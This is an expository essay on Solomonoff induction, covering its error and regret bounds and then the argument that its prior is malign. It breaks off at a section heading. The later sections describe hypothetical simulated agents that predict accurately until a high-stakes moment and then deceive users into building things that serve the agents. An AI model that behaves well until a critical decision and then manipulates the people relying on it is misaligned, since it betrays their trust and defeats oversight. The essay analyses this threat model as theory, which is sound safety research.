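# Solomonoff induction as a guaranteed predictor, and the objection that its prior is malign

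## Predicting a sequence with every program at once

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical method for predicting how a sequence of observations will continue. It treats every computer program as a hypothesis about where the sequence comes from, gives shorter programs more weight, lowers the weight of programs that predict badly, and forecasts with the weighted average of their predictions. The American researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed it in 1964. No computer can run it exactly, but learning theorists still use it as an ideal for judging practical methods, largely because its total error has a provable limit.

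Some programs compute whole universes, and in some of those universes goal-directed beings (simulated agents) might arise and realise that somebody elsewhere is using their universe as a hypothesis. They could make the forecasts accurate until an important moment and then false. Critics of the method object that this makes its prior malign, meaning open to this kind of manipulation. The guarantee and the objection rest on the same few definitions.

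### Forecasts, losses and mixtures

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, defines a predictor as a rule that takes any finite string of past bits and gives a probability that the next bit is 0 and a probability that it is 1. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, points out that classification also fits this setting. If each case is written down followed by its label, guessing the next label means guessing the next item of a sequence.

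Log loss scores a forecast as minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it assigned to what happened. The loss is one bit if the forecast assigned probability 1/2 to the bit that occurred, two bits if it assigned 1/4, and infinite if it assigned zero. The probabilities of successive bits multiply, so their losses add, and a predictor's total loss on a string is minus the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the whole string. The regret of one predictor against another is its total loss minus the other's on the same data.

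A Bayesian mixture combines many hypotheses into one predictor. Each hypothesis is a probability distribution over sequences. Each starts with a positive weight, and the weights sum to at most one. The mixture's probability for a string is the weighted sum of the probabilities that the hypotheses give it.

A simple example has three hypotheses about a sequence of bits. The first, with weight 1/2, is that a fair coin produces the bits. The second, with weight 1/4, is that every bit is 1. The third, with weight 1/8, is that the bits alternate 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. The remaining 1/8 is unassigned. The table covers the arrival of the bits 1, 0, 1, 0. Each hypothesis's entry is its starting weight times the probability it gives to all the bits so far.

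| Latest bit | Fair coin | Always 1 | Alternating | Total | Mixture's forecast for that bit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none yet | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 7/8 | |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 5/8 | 5/8 |
| 0 | 1/8 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 2/5 |
| 1 | 1/16 | 0 | 1/8 | 3/16 | 3/4 |
| 0 | 1/32 | 0 | 1/8 | 5/32 | 5/6 |

Dividing the last row by its total gives the new weights: 1/5 for the fair coin, 0 for "always 1" and 4/5 for alternation. Alternation started with a quarter of the coin's weight and now has four times the coin's weight. The next forecast is the hypotheses' forecasts averaged with these new weights, so the probability of a 1 is 1/5 × 1/2 + 4/5 × 1, or 9/10.

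The mixture gave the string 1010 a probability of 5/32, which is a total loss of about 2.68 bits. The alternating hypothesis lost nothing, so the mixture's regret against it is also about 2.68 bits. If the alternation goes on forever, that regret rises towards 3 bits but never exceeds it, because the total in the table cannot fall below the 1/8 that the alternating hypothesis contributes.

### Programs, and how long they are

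Three hypotheses are too few for a general method, and nothing so far justifies their weights. Solomonoff proposed including every hypothesis that a program can express and setting each one's weight according to the length of its program.

Running the programs requires a fixed machine. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a fixed table of rules and unlimited memory. A universal machine is a Turing machine that can imitate any other, given a description of that machine as part of its input. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) compares it to an ordinary computer, a single piece of hardware that behaves like whatever program it runs. For sequence prediction, the machine should also read its input and write its output from left to right, and never erase an output bit.

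The programs should be self-delimiting, so that the machine can tell from the bits alone where a program ends. No program is then the beginning of another. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* gives a standard way to do this, which is to put the program's length before the program, and the number of digits in that length before the length. A program of 1,000 bits would start with ten 1s and a 0, to show that its length has ten binary digits, followed by the number 1,000 in binary and then the program itself. This adds 21 bits.

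The toy weights fit this scheme if the code for the fair coin is 0, the code for "always 1" is 10 and the code for alternation is 110. An input generated by fair coin flips begins with those codes with probability 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 respectively. In the remaining eighth of cases it begins with 111, which codes for nothing. In general, the input begins with a given n-bit program with probability 2^−n. No self-delimiting program is the beginning of another, so an input can begin with at most one of them, and their probabilities sum to at most one.

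The complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest self-delimiting program that makes the fixed universal machine print x. A row of a thousand 9s has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A thousand digits from a fair ten-sided die almost certainly have no description much shorter than the digits themselves. Similarly, the complexity of a hypothesis, K(μ), is the length of the shortest program for its distribution μ. In *The Complexity of Finite Objects* (1970), Zvonkin and Levin set out Andrei Kolmogorov's proof that no program can compute K for every string. A search can still find upper estimates of K that improve as it runs longer.

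### The universal prior, in two forms

Under one definition, M(x) is the probability that the universal machine's output begins with the string x when its input is an endless run of fair coin flips. This probability equals the sum of 2^−length over all the programs that print something beginning with x, counting each program only up to the bit at which x is complete. A program ten bits longer than another adds about a thousandth as much.

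The other definition is a mixture like the one in the table, with an endless list of hypotheses:

ξ(x) = the sum, over all hypotheses ν, of 2^−K(ν) × ν(x)

The list contains every distribution that some program can approximate from below with ever better estimates. Some programs print a few bits and then run forever without printing more. No general test can find them all in advance, so the mixture has to include them. Once such a program stops printing, its probability counts toward neither the continuation with 0 nor the one with 1, so the probabilities of the two continuations can sum to less than the probability of the string itself.

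The two definitions agree up to a constant factor because the random input can be split into two parts. The first flips describe some machine, which the universal machine then simulates, using the later flips as that machine's random input. A machine run on random input defines a probability distribution over outputs, so the first flips choose a hypothesis and the later ones draw a sequence from it. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* shows that the definitions match exactly if each hypothesis is weighted by the chance that random input begins with a description of it. With weights of 2^−K, they match within a factor that does not depend on x.

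The term "universal prior" refers to both the weights on programs and the sequence probabilities that result from those weights. The universal predictor conditions those probabilities on the data so far, so the probability it assigns to a 1 after x is M(x1) divided by M(x).

Different weights on the hypotheses can give the same probability to every sequence. The discussion under *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* gives an example with three hypotheses, one of which is an even blend of the other two. A mixture with a third of the weight on each gives every string the same probability as a mixture with half on each of the two ingredients and none on the blend. So dividing up the list differently can change how much weight a kind of hypothesis holds without changing the forecast.

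### Dominance

For every hypothesis μ in the list, and for every string x,

ξ(x) ≥ 2^−K(μ) × μ(x)

This property is called dominance. It holds because ξ(x) is a sum of nonnegative terms, and the right-hand side is one of them. The same holds for M up to a constant factor.

A factor like 2^−1,000 matters little over a long sequence, because it stays fixed while the probabilities of long strings keep shrinking. A fair coin gives any particular string of a million bits a probability of 2^−1,000,000. A mixture in which the fair coin had a complexity of 1,000 bits (far more than it needs) would give that string a probability of at least 2^−1,001,000. Averaged over the million forecasts, the difference is at most a thousandth of a bit per forecast. The bounds on the universal predictor's total error all come from this inequality.

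Sterkenburg doubts that a preference for simplicity explains the method's reliability, though people often present it as a formal version of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations. He notes that one could replace the fair coin flips with almost any other computable source of random input and still get the same family of universal priors, but without the neat link between weight and program length. The predictor is provably reliable because of dominance, which does not depend on how anyone writes the prior down. That seems right about the proofs, but program length still matters a great deal for working out which hypotheses get the most weight under a given machine, and the malign prior objection is a claim about those weights.

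### What the choice of machine leaves open

K depends on the universal machine, but the invariance theorem, which Zvonkin and Levin credit to Kolmogorov and Solomonoff, bounds the difference. For any two universal machines, there is a number c such that every string's complexities on the two machines differ by at most c bits. Each machine can run an interpreter for the other, so a program written for one runs on the other with the interpreter placed in front of it. This lengthens the program by the length of the interpreter.

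The theorem puts no limit on c. A difference of 100 bits changes a hypothesis's weight by a factor of about 10^30. Rathmanner and Hutter concede that every string has a complexity of 1 on some universal machine. They regard such machines as contrived, because the string would have to be built into the hardware, and they suggest calling a machine natural if a short interpreter for it exists on some agreed reference machine. But there is no agreed reference machine, and they admit that picking the most natural one would be circular.

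Sterkenburg explains that if one fixes two machines and then lets a sequence grow, the complexities per bit on the two machines converge, but if one fixes the sequence first and then picks the machines, the gap can be any size. Even with two fixed machines, the forecasts need not converge to each other on every sequence. Hutter accepts that forecasts for strings shorter than a typical interpreter can be arbitrary, and proposes putting all existing scientific knowledge in front of the data so that the predictor never faces a short string. This reduces the effect of differences between reasonable machines, but it does not single out one machine, and simulated agents might exploit whichever one the user chooses.

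### When the truth is on the list

A prediction problem is realizable if the hypotheses include the true source, the distribution that generates the data. For the three-hypothesis mixture, predicting a fair coin is realizable. Predicting a coin that lands heads a third of the time is not, and no amount of data will bring the mixture's forecasts to 1/3.

Dominance holds for any string, whatever produced it. Concluding that the forecasts approach the true probabilities requires realizability. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes the resulting design problem as choosing the class of hypotheses that makes this assumption least restrictive. Hutter chooses the class of everything computable, arguing that a physical system outside it would overturn the widely held view that a Turing machine can compute whatever any physical process can. Sterkenburg replies that this is still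 an assumption about nature, and is hard to assess. A world that contains the predictor is a difficult case for the assumption, because no program can compute the predictor.

### Where the theory came from

According to the obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, Solomonoff wanted a general theory of inductive reasoning without the shortcomings of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's theory. Complexity was a by-product of his work on the prior. Kolmogorov and the mathematician Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea of complexity independently. In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964), Solomonoff offered several models, discussed how much they depend on the choice of machine, and warned in the abstract that "few rigorous results are presented".

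Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov's, made the idea rigorous in work of 1970 and 1971. The survey by Zvonkin and Levin contains his theorem that, among the distributions that programs can approximate from below, one dominates all the others. Zvonkin and Levin also note that no such distribution exists among the fully computable ones, which was one reason to bring in the wider class, which includes distributions that lose some probability.

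Dominance and the error bounds that follow from it concern totals over a whole sequence. People who consult a predictor usually care about a particular forecast, perhaps one on which an important decision depends. Hutter writes that after a fixed number of observations the total bounds "give no guarantee on the next instance". The dispute is over whether this lack of a guarantee is harmless, or whether the universal prior gives real weight to programs whose inhabitants would wait for an important decision and exploit it then.

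## The case for universal prediction as a guaranteed predictor

Defenders rely on a chain of short proofs that starts from dominance. If some program can compute the probabilities of the true source μ, then K(μ) alone limits the universal predictor's total error, however long the sequence runs. Solomonoff proved the central result in 1978, fourteen years after he proposed the method. In *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, Hutter regards this result as the main justification for using the method on long sequences of low complexity. He later extended the result from forecasts to guesses and decisions.

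### Regret on every sequence

By dominance, the universal prior gives any string x a probability of at least 2^−K(μ) × μ(x). Taking minus the base-2 logarithm of both sides turns this into a statement about log loss:

loss of the universal predictor on x ≤ loss of μ on x + K(μ)

So the universal predictor's regret against μ is at most K(μ) bits. Sterkenburg proves this in one line. Like dominance, the bound holds for every hypothesis in the mixture and for every string, whatever produced it.

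For a source with a complexity of 1,000 bits, the universal predictor's regret bound is no better over the first 1,000 steps than the bound for a predictor that always answers 1/2. That predictor loses exactly one bit per step, so its regret over those steps is also at most 1,000 bits. On longer sequences its regret can keep growing, while the universal predictor's regret stays within 1,000 bits.

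### From regret to squared error

Regret compares losses on the bits that actually arrived. To measure how far the forecasts are from the true probabilities, the proof averages over the sequences that μ might generate.

At some step, let y be the true probability that the next bit is 1, given the bits so far, and let z be the universal predictor's probability for the same thing. If μ generates the next bit, the predictor's expected extra loss at that step is

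d = y ln(y/z) + (1 − y) ln((1 − y)/(1 − z))

The quantity d is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, between the two forecasts. It is zero when z equals y and positive otherwise. With the natural logarithm, d is measured in nats, and one bit equals ln 2 (about 0.693) nats.

Regret on a whole string is a sum of one term per step, and the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. So the expected regret over n steps equals the expected sum of the divergences. Since regret is at most K(μ) bits on every string, its average is too:

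expected value of (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) ≤ K(μ) ln 2

Regret on a particular sequence can fall after rising, because a wrong forecast sometimes happens to give the actual outcome a higher probability than μ does. The divergences are never negative, so their running total never falls, and its expected value is at most K(μ) ln 2.

(Because the universal prior's forecasts for 0 and 1 can sum to less than one, Hutter rescales them. Rescaling only raises them, so dominance still holds.)

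The next step is Pinsker's inequality, which for forecasts of a single bit reads

2(y − z)² ≤ d

We can prove this by holding y fixed and varying z. Both sides are zero when z = y. The difference d − 2(y − z)² changes with z at the rate (z − y) × (1/(z(1 − z)) − 4). Since z(1 − z) is at most 1/4, the second factor is never negative. The difference therefore never decreases as z moves away from y in either direction, so it is never below zero.

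Putting the two inequalities together gives Solomonoff's result:

expected sum of (y − z)² over all steps ≤ ½ K(μ) ln 2

Hutter (2003), in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, states the limit in this form, up to an additive constant that comes from using M instead of the mixture ξ. Other papers give a limit of K(μ) ln 2, without the factor of one half, because they add up the squared errors for every possible next symbol. With two symbols, an error of 0.1 in the probability of a 1 means an error of −0.1 in the probability of a 0, which doubles the sum.

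Hutter's *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* proves that the version of the bound that sums over all symbols has the same limit, K(μ) ln 2, for any finite alphabet. The proof groups symbols by whether the forecast overestimates or underestimates their probability, which reduces the problem to two symbols. Encoding each symbol as a block of bits is not enough to prove this result, because a predictor of symbols has to forecast the whole block before it sees any of it.

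### A source of 1,000 bits

Suppose K(μ) is 1,000 bits. The bound is then 1,000 × ln 2, or about 693 nats, and the expected sum of squared errors in the probability of a 1 is at most half of that, about 347. Every step at which the forecast is off by more than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the sum. The expected number of such steps is therefore at most about 34,700, even if the sequence is infinite. For errors of more than 0.01, the same calculation gives a maximum of about 3.5 million.

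These are expected numbers, and an unlucky sequence could contain more large errors. Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* uses the simplest way to allow for this, which gives a less than 1 in 100 chance of exceeding the limit a hundredfold. A hundred times the limit is 3.5 million errors larger than 0.1, so this is not very reassuring.

Hutter reports a much sharper result, which uses the squared Hellinger distance, the sum of the squared differences between the square roots of the forecast probabilities and the square roots of the true ones. The chance that these distances add up to more than K(μ) ln 2 + c is at most e^(−c/2). An error of 0.1 in the probability of a bit means a squared Hellinger distance of at least 0.01. If K(μ) is 1,000 bits and c is 20, the chance of more than about 71,300 such errors is therefore less than 1 in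 20,000. So the guarantee is nearly as good for the sequence a user actually gets as it is on average.

### Convergence with probability 1

The bound on the expected sum of squared errors does not depend on n, so it also holds for an infinite sequence. A nonnegative quantity with a finite expected value is finite with probability 1, so the squared errors along the sequence have a finite sum with μ-probability 1. The errors must then shrink towards zero, so the universal predictor's forecasts converge to the true probabilities.

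"With μ-probability 1" means that the sequences on which convergence fails have total probability zero under μ. For example, a fair coin could land heads forever, and the predictor would then become confident of heads, but that sequence has probability zero.

Hutter explains that one predictor can converge to every computable source, even though the sources disagree, because different sources typically generate different sequences. The predictor can use the data to distinguish the sources, so it does not need to suit all of them at once. The theorem does not determine when the large errors occur.

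### Wrong guesses

Some users need a definite guess, so suppose that the predictor always names the bit it considers more likely.

The simplest case is a deterministic source, meaning a program of K bits that prints one fixed sequence. By dominance, the universal prior gives every initial stretch of that sequence a probability of at least 2^−K, so the predictor's total log loss never exceeds K bits. Whenever its best guess for the next bit is wrong, it had given the actual bit a probability of at most 1/2, which adds at least one bit of log loss. The predictor therefore makes at most K wrong guesses, however long the sequence is.

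The forecasts also improve faster here than in the general case. If the predictor gives the correct bit a probability of p, its error is 1 − p, which is at most −ln p. So the sum of the errors, not just of their squares, is at most K ln 2. The predictor gives the wrong bit a probability of more than 0.1 on at most about 6,930 steps, compared with 34,700 in the general case.

Hutter uses a counting argument to show that no method of guessing could improve much on the limit of K wrong guesses. A similar argument uses all the sequences that start with any 1,000 bits and continue with zeros forever. Most of these sequences need a program of about 1,000 bits, and any method of guessing will be wrong on each of the first 1,000 steps of at least one of them.

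When the source is random, even a predictor that has μ makes mistakes, so the universal predictor should be judged by how many more it makes. Convergence of the forecasts does not directly settle this. If the true probability of a 1 is 0.501 and the forecast is 0.499, the forecast is excellent, but it leads the predictor to guess 0 when 1 is more likely. That guess raises the probability of a mistake only slightly, from 0.499 to 0.501.

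This trade-off makes a bound possible. Suppose the likelier bit has true probability y. An informed predictor predicts that bit and errs with probability 1 − y. If the universal predictor predicts the other bit, it errs with probability y, so its extra chance of error is g = 2y − 1. Its forecast must have given the likelier bit a probability of at most 1/2, so it was off by at least g/2. By Pinsker's inequality, this uses at least g²/2 nats of the budget. For a given budget, the expected number of extra errors is largest when they are spread evenly over the sequence, so over n steps it is at most √(2n K(μ) ln 2).

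Hutter sharpens this by putting the informed predictor's own expected errors, E, in place of the number of steps:

expected extra errors ≤ H + √(4EH + H²), where H is at most K(μ) ln 2

He first proves that, at any single step, the universal predictor's chance of error is at most (1 + A) times the informed predictor's, plus (1 + B) times the divergence d. Here A is any positive number and B = A/4 + 1/A. Adding up this bound over the steps and choosing the best value of A gives the formula.

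For a deterministic source, E is zero and the formula allows up to 2H errors, or about 1.4 per bit of program length. This is somewhat looser than the direct argument above, which gives one per bit. For a random source, with K(μ) at 1,000 bits and an informed predictor that errs a third of the time, the formula gives numbers like the following.

| Steps | Informed predictor's expected errors | Extra errors, at most | Extra errors per 100 steps |
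| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 3,333 | 3,811 | 38 |
| 1 million | 333,333 | 31,100 | 3.1 |
| 100 million | 33.3 million | 304,700 | 0.3 |

The bound is useless after 10,000 steps because it allows the predictor to do worse than a coin flip, but after 100 million steps the universal predictor is almost as good as one given the correct hypothesis at the start.

The bound on squared error alone does not prove this. In Hutter's example, an informed predictor's chance of error at step n is about 1/n², while the universal predictor's is about 1/n. The informed predictor would make finitely many errors and the universal one infinitely many, yet the squared errors in the forecasts could still have a finite sum. The separate bound on guesses rules out this case.

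### Decisions with stakes

Hutter illustrates the difference between forecasting and guessing with a betting game. A dealer has two dice, one with four black faces and two white, the other with two black and four white. The dealer chooses between them by a fixed rule that the player does not know. Each round costs $3 to play and returns $5 for a correct guess of the colour.

A player who knew the rule and always named the more likely colour would be right two times in three and make about 33 cents a round. If that player instead guessed at random, naming each colour as often as it comes up, they would be right only five times in nine and lose about 22 cents a round. The universal predictor does not know the rule, but if it always names the colour it considers more likely, it is in profit after at most about 229 rounds per bit of the rule's complexity, up to an additive constant. For a 20-bit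 rule, that limit is about 4,600 rounds, ignoring the constant, though the predictor could be in profit much sooner.

The same reasoning applies to any decision whose loss depends on what happens next. Suppose each decision has a loss between 0 and 1, and let L be the expected total loss for someone who knows μ and always chooses the best action. Hutter shows that the square root of the universal predictor's expected total loss exceeds √L by at most √(2K(μ) ln 2), which is about 37 when K(μ) is 1,000 bits. In that case, if L is a million, the universal predictor's expected total loss is at most about 1,076,000, which is 7.6 percent more than L.

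These results depend on two conditions that matter for the dispute about malign hypotheses. First, the loss from any one decision has a fixed limit, so a single mistake can never outweigh millions of good decisions. Second, the user's actions must not affect the sequence being predicted. Hutter's example is deciding whether to carry an umbrella, which does not affect the weather. He notes that he had not yet proved loss bounds for an agent that does influence what it predicts.

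### Looking further ahead

Many decisions depend on more than the next symbol. The divergence between two forecasts of the next m symbols is the sum of the expected divergences at each of those m steps. If the predictor forecasts the next ten bits at every step, each step's divergence is counted at most ten times. The total expected divergence of these longer forecasts is therefore at most ten times K(μ) ln 2, which is still finite.

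Another result puts no limit on the horizon. Rathmanner and Hutter apply a 1962 theorem by Blackwell and Dubins to show that, with μ-probability 1, the universal predictor's probabilities converge to the true ones for every event about the rest of the sequence, including events that depend on infinitely many future symbols. In their example, if the source never produces a white raven, the probability that the predictor gives to the claim "no raven will ever be white" approaches 1. Unlike the result for ten bits, this one gives no rate of convergence.

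For a deterministic source, the proof is short. The probability that the universal prior gives to the first n symbols of the true sequence cannot rise as n grows, and it never drops below 2^−K, so it converges to a positive number. When n is large, the probabilities of the first n symbols and of any longer opening stretch are both close to that number. Dividing the second by the first gives the probability that the predictor, having seen the first n symbols, assigns to the rest of the longer stretch, so that probability is close to 1.

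The observations so far also affect how many errors to expect later. Rathmanner and Hutter's bound on the expected Hellinger distances after the first n observations replaces K(μ) with the complexity of μ given those observations, plus a small term K(n). In their example, the source repeats one image whose complexity is about a million bits. At the start, the bound is proportional to a million bits. After one copy, the shortest program for μ only needs an instruction to repeat what came before, so the bound on the remaining distances is tiny.

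They connect this with David Hume's objection that all induction assumes that the future will resemble the past. Their bound does not assume this. If the future differs from the past, μ remains complex even given the data, and the bound on future errors stays large. Mathematically, this is a good answer to Hume. It is less reassuring to a user, who does not know μ and so cannot tell from the data how much more error the bound allows.

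### What no rival can improve on

A bound can be true but still poor if another method has a much better one. Defenders of Solomonoff induction give several arguments that no other method does.

The most direct guarantee is a bound on regret, which is the universal predictor's total log loss minus a rival's. Every computable predictor corresponds to a hypothesis in the mixture, so the regret against any computable rival ρ is at most K(ρ) bits on any sequence, where K(ρ) is the length of the shortest program for ρ. A rival that takes 5,000 bits to write down can never be more than 5,000 bits ahead, even if its designer built it for exactly this sequence. The bound is constant in the sense that it does not grow with the data, but it differs between rivals and has no upper limit across all of them.

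Hutter also bounds the number of errors the universal predictor makes when it guesses each next bit. If μ is computable, its expected errors exceed those of any other predictor, computable or not, by at most a term that grows with the square root of the other predictor's expected errors. This is because no predictor can expect fewer errors than one that always guesses the bit more likely under μ, and the universal predictor does nearly as well as that one.

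Hutter also proves that the mixture is Pareto-optimal, which means that no other predictor does at least as well under every hypothesis and better under one of them. For log loss, the proof averages a predictor's expected losses under each hypothesis, using the mixture's weights. This average equals the predictor's expected loss on data drawn from the mixture itself, and the mixture's own forecasts minimize that loss. A rival that was no worse under any hypothesis and better under one would have a smaller average, which is impossible.

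Pareto-optimality is a weak property, however. A predictor that always used the fair coin's probabilities would also be Pareto-optimal, because no predictor can beat it when the source is a fair coin. A mixture with any positive weights has the property too, so Pareto-optimality gives no reason to prefer weights of 2^−K.

The argument for those weights comes from coding. Suppose a program of r bits computes some other set of weights. Given that program, a hypothesis of weight w can be described in about −log₂ w further bits, by assigning shorter codes to hypotheses with larger weights. So the complexity of every hypothesis is at most about r − log₂ w, and switching to weights of 2^−K worsens the regret bound by at most about r bits. Hutter presents this result, that weights of 2^−K give the best bounds to within a constant, as a version of Occam's razor. As with the choice of machine, the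 constant can be large, so the argument supports the universal weights against simple alternatives, but much less against a prior that encodes a great deal of specific knowledge.

### If no program can compute the world

The convergence results assume that μ is in the mixture. Sterkenburg cautions against taking a computable world for granted, citing the statistician Schervish, who joked that nature, as far as he knew, is not subject to statisticians' limits on computation.

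A mild violation of the assumption does little harm. Hutter considers a true source that is missing from the mixture but close to a source in it. If the total divergence between the two never exceeds c nats, the universal predictor's error bound is the complexity of the source in the mixture times ln 2, plus c, and the proofs are otherwise unchanged.

A coin whose chance of heads is an uncomputable number is a harder case. No hypothesis in the mixture has exactly that bias, and the total divergence from any hypothesis with a fixed nearby bias grows with every flip. Laplace's rule, which is simple and computable, still learns the bias. After h heads in n flips, it assigns probability (h + 1)/(n + 2) to heads on the next flip. Its total divergence from the truth grows only like half the natural logarithm of n, about 7 nats after a million flips.

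Rathmanner and Hutter show that for any source, computable or not, the universal predictor's total divergence exceeds that of any computable predictor ρ by at most K(ρ) ln 2 nats, plus a constant. If Laplace's rule takes 100 bits to write down, then after a million coin flips the universal predictor's total divergence is at most about 76 nats, ignoring that constant. By Pinsker's inequality, its typical error is then at most about 0.006. Because the total grows without limit, the argument from a finite sum to convergence no longer applies, but the average error per step still goes to zero.

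The defenders' general reply is that the regret bound assumes nothing about where the data came from, so it holds even in an uncomputable world. If some computable predictor does well there, the universal predictor does nearly as well. Sterkenburg compares this with the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction. Reichenbach conceded that nobody can show that induction will succeed, but argued that it succeeds whenever success is possible.

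On this reply, the universal predictor need not converge to the truth. Suppose each bit of a sequence is one to which the predictor gave a probability of 1/2 or less. The predictor then loses at least one bit at every step and never learns to predict the sequence. No program can print this sequence, because the predictor makes only finitely many wrong guesses on any computable sequence. After n steps the universal predictor has lost at least n bits, and it is never more than K(ρ) bits behind a computable predictor ρ, so ρ has lost at least n − K(ρ) bits. A predictor that always answers 1/2 loses exactly n bits, so ρ can beat it by at most K(ρ) bits, however long the sequence runs.

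Sterkenburg adds that one version of the reply is false, because the universal predictor's forecasts can fail to converge to the bits of a sequence even when some computable predictor's forecasts do. The regret bound limits only the difference between the two predictors' total losses. It does not guarantee that their forecasts converge to each other on every sequence.

His more basic complaint is that the universal predictor is itself not computable. If only computable methods count as real rivals, then by the same standard the universal predictor is not a method anyone could use. Solomonoff did not think this mattered much. One of his *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, from 2009, says that incomputability "in no way inhibits its use for practical prediction". The theorems do not support him, because they apply to the exact predictor and do not automatically carry over to its approximations.

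## The case that the universal prior is malign

In a 2016 blog post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that if someone had the universal predictor and used it for important decisions, simulated agents would probably supply the largest part of its forecasts. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) retells the argument at length and adds examples and rough numbers. The dispute has continued, and *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index on the forum LessWrong, lists ten posts from 2018 to 2025.

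Neither Christiano nor Xu proves that the prior is malign. The argument is a chain of steps, each of which sounds plausible and adds some number of bits to the description of the malign hypothesis. The total must be small enough to compete with the description length of the intended hypothesis, which predicts the data by describing the real process and the sensor that records it.

### The cost of pointing at a camera

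Christiano imagines that in 2020 somebody builds a camera for an AI, conditions the universal prior on the bits the camera records, and uses the forecasts to make decisions with large economic effects. The intended hypothesis for those bits is a program that contains the laws of physics and an output channel, which is a rule for reading a string of bits out of the universe the program computes.

The laws of physics may be short, but the output channel takes a long description. That description has to pick out Earth from all the planets and this camera from everything on Earth, and then specify how the camera moves and how it turns light into bits. The camera's location is arbitrary in terms of fundamental physics, so much of the intended hypothesis is spent specifying it. A program that found the same data without spelling out the location might be shorter.

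### Short programs that take the long way round

Xu lists several programs that would predict what a particular person types next. A program could simulate the person and the surrounding room, the whole Earth, or the whole universe from its beginning, and read off the typing. It could also simulate a different universe whose inhabitants are simulating ours, and read the typing from their simulation.

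Simulating only the room may need the longest program, even though it sounds simplest. The starting state of a room with a person in it takes a great deal of text to write down, while the starting state of the universe may take very little. Xu thinks the whole-universe program could well be shorter, even including the instructions for finding the person.

It would take unimaginably longer to run, but the universal prior counts only a program's length and ignores its running time. A loop that repeats 10^100 times can even be shorter than one that repeats 4,718,293,605 times, because 10^100 is easier to write. So a hypothesis can run a universe for billions of years before it outputs anything, and pay only for the bits that say when to start. (A prior that penalised slow programs would treat such hypotheses differently.)

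Xu uses an invented programming language called python^10 to explain how a roundabout program can be the shortest one. It works like the ordinary language Python, except that a letter or digit outside quotation marks counts only if the programmer types it ten times in a row. The obvious program for printing "Hello, world!" repeats each letter of the command `print` ten times and is 67 characters long. But Python also has a command, `exec`, that runs quoted text as a program. Repeating each letter of `exec` ten times and putting the ordinary one-line program in quotation marks takes 66 characters. The difference is much larger in longer programs, because each additional letter takes one character inside the quotation marks instead of ten outside them.

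Nearly every shortest program in python^10 would therefore be an ordinary Python program inside `exec`. If python^10 had security checks that Python lacked, the shortest programs would all bypass them. Xu worries that a universe whose inhabitants simulate ours could work like `exec`. The shortest program that outputs our data might do so by simulating that universe, and the forecasts would then depend on what its inhabitants chose to do.

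### From simple laws to agents with a motive

Very simple rules can produce complicated worlds. In Conway's Game of Life, for example, each cell in a grid is alive or dead, and its next state depends only on its present state and on how many of its eight neighbours are alive. Patterns in the game can grow without limit. Christiano guesses that Turing machines with only two to four internal states can run universes in which life could arise.

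The program for such a universe does not have to specify life. Xu argues that evolution is simple enough to occur in many universes, and that agents with almost any goal benefit from gathering resources. If some of these agents spread, they control much of what happens late in their universe's history.

The agents may eventually work out the laws of their universe and discover that a very short program generates it. They would then know that their behaviour affects the universal prior, because some short programs compute their universe and output part of what happens there. If people elsewhere base decisions on the universal prior, the agents could influence those decisions. Xu's example, which he admits is contrived, is a user who asks the predictor what computer program to write and run next. The agents could get the user to build something that serves their goals, or even a copy of themselves.

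Not every civilisation would try this, but Christiano points out that allowing for that takes few bits. If only one civilisation in 1,000 tried, the hypothesis would lose as much weight as it would from ten extra bits of program. In a later retelling, he describes a civilisation that tries with a probability of 1 percent and otherwise uses its resources for other things, which is a penalty of just under seven bits.

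To learn who uses the universal prior, the agents would have to study a great many other universes, using computing power they could otherwise devote to things they value directly. Xu replies that the computing power required is roughly fixed, while the number of universes they might influence is large, and that some civilisations will have far more computing power than others. He concedes that the agents could need much more if they must simulate some other world's history exactly.

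### Taking control of an output channel

Xu uses our own universe as an example of an output channel that agents can control. Some program in the mixture simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, outputs 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 if not. Anyone who could move iron to and from the Moon could make that program output any message they liked.

This channel is too complicated to have much weight, so the agents would look for simpler ones. In the Game of Life, it may take fewer bits to pick out a cell that was alive at the start than one in some random place, and fewer to report the cell's state than to report its opposite. The agents could write to many channels at once. Since each extra bit of complexity halves a channel's weight, a few small regions of space might give them most of the influence available. Whether agents could identify the right channel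 from inside their universe is one of the most disputed steps in the argument.

### Copying the data, then deviating

The agents can have influence only if their hypothesis survives the user's data. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (nostalgebraist, 2024) quotes Christiano's account of how they would achieve this. The agents would search the universes they care about for places where somebody uses the universal prior to make important decisions, preferring users whose version of the prior gives a large weight to the agents' own universe. They would then choose one of these places at random, favoring the more important ones, and write their best forecast of its data into the output channel. nostalgebraist doubts that this search is possible, because no program can compute the universal prior.

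If the chosen place is where the user's data come from, the hypothesis forecasts well and keeps its weight while worse predictors lose theirs. This continues until a critical moment, when a high-stakes decision depends on the prediction.

*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes people using the predictor to read someone's conclusions a year early. They feed it data from a sensor and ask it to predict the next bits, knowing that those bits will come from a person who is about to spend a year thinking in a sealed room. If malign hypotheses hold most of the weight when they ask, the prediction could be a message written to manipulate the people reading it.

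Christiano suspects that some agents would keep predicting accurately, but he expects most to have an agenda and at some point to give up part of their weight in exchange for influence.

### Must a program that turns malign be longer?

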